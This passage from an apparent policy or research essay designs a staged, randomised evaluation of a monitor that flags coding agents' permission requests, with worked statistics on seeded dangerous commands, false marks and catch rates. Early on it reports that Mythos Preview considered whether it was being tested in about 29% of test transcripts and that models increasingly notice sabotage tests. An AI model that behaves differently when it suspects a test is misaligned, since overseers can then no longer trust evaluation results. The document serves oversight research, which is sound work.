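ARIA is a research programme, so it doesn't decide whether a company may release a product. Its pilot used low-stakes tasks such as discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. A version for oversight would have to measure whether people stop an agent's harmful actions, and use randomised comparisons to test whether a monitor helps.

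The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation. It notes that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, considered whether it was being tested. AISI also urges caution about its own sabotage tests because models increasingly notice them. Live data could reduce this problem, but staged deployment only slows a release unless someone decides in advance what result would stop it from widening.

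### A design for a coding-agent monitor

Suppose a company's 500 developers each answer about 20 permission requests from coding agents per working day, or about 10,000 in total. The company wants to add a monitor that marks suspicious requests and gives a reason, but developers will still make the decision. The thresholds below are examples, and the company would set its own before seeing any results.

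| Stage | What happens | Size | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored actions | The monitor scores past incidents, disguised commands and ordinary work | Several hundred harmful actions | It misses too many of any serious type |
| Silent running | The monitor marks live requests, but developers don't see the marks | 10 working days, 100,000 requests | More than one false mark per developer per day |
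| Small live study | 20 developers see the marks | 10 working days, 4,000 requests, 20 seeds | Ten or more missed seeds, or any irreversible harm linked to the monitor |
| Randomised comparison | A random half of the 500 developers see the marks | 12 working days, 120,000 requests, 600 seeds | Developers with marks catch fewer seeds |
| After release | Seeding continues, and the company hides some marks on reversible actions | Continuous | A clear fall in the catch rate |

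The limit on false marks is strict enough to affect whether the company continues. At the 0.4% false-positive rate of Anthropic's full monitor, each developer would see a false mark about once every 12 days. At the 8.5% rate of the monitor's first stage alone, each would see almost two a day, and the company would stop because that exceeds the limit.

The rule about missed seeds is meant to detect a serious failure early. If developers catch 80% of dangerous commands on average, they would miss ten or more of 20 in only about one in 400 such studies. If they catch as few as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the study would almost certainly stop. Someone outside the monitor's development team should choose the seeds and apply the rules.

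In the randomised comparison, both groups should get the same mix of seeds, including some that the monitor fails to mark. The company could then use the catch rates to fill in the inequality for whether a tool helps. Suppose the monitor marks 83% of the seeds, and developers who see the marks catch 90% of the marked seeds and 40% of the unmarked ones. They catch 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.40, or about 82% of all seeds. If developers without the marks catch 70%, the monitor helps.

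The comparison can also reveal errors of omission. If developers without the marks catch 55% of the seeds that the monitor missed, and those with the marks catch 40%, the difference suggests that people check less when they see no mark. However, each group would have only about 50 such seeds, so the study could detect a large drop but could not reliably detect a drop of this size.

About 290 seeds per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 70%. With 250 developers in each group, most would see only one or two seeds. A company with fewer reviewers would need more seeds, because each reviewer would judge several and one person's results tend to be alike. If each reviewer judged ten seeds and the correlation between one reviewer's results were 0.1, the company would need about 560 seeds per group.

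The company may also want to show that very few dangerous commands get past both the monitor and the developer. If none of 300 seeded commands gets past both, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar commands would. At one seeded command per 200 requests, this test takes 60,000 requests. The company in the example would need six working days to reach that number. A company with 20 developers would need 150 working days, and the agent would probably have changed by then.

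That test is also hard to pass. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of catching all 300 seeds. Allowing one miss makes the test fairer but raises the number of seeds needed to about 470. The system in the example misses about 18% and would have no realistic chance of passing. The company could reserve this standard for a few of the worst actions, such as deleting a live database, and add a second reviewer for those. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an overseer who does not benefit from approval, which would exclude a developer who wants the agent to finish the job.

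After a major update, the company could randomly give half the developers the new version and compare catch rates again. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 12 working days, which is too long for a product that changes every week. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 80 seeds per group, or just over three days. A weekly check could therefore catch a large, sudden drop in the catch rate, but the company would have to combine several months of results to detect a slow decline.
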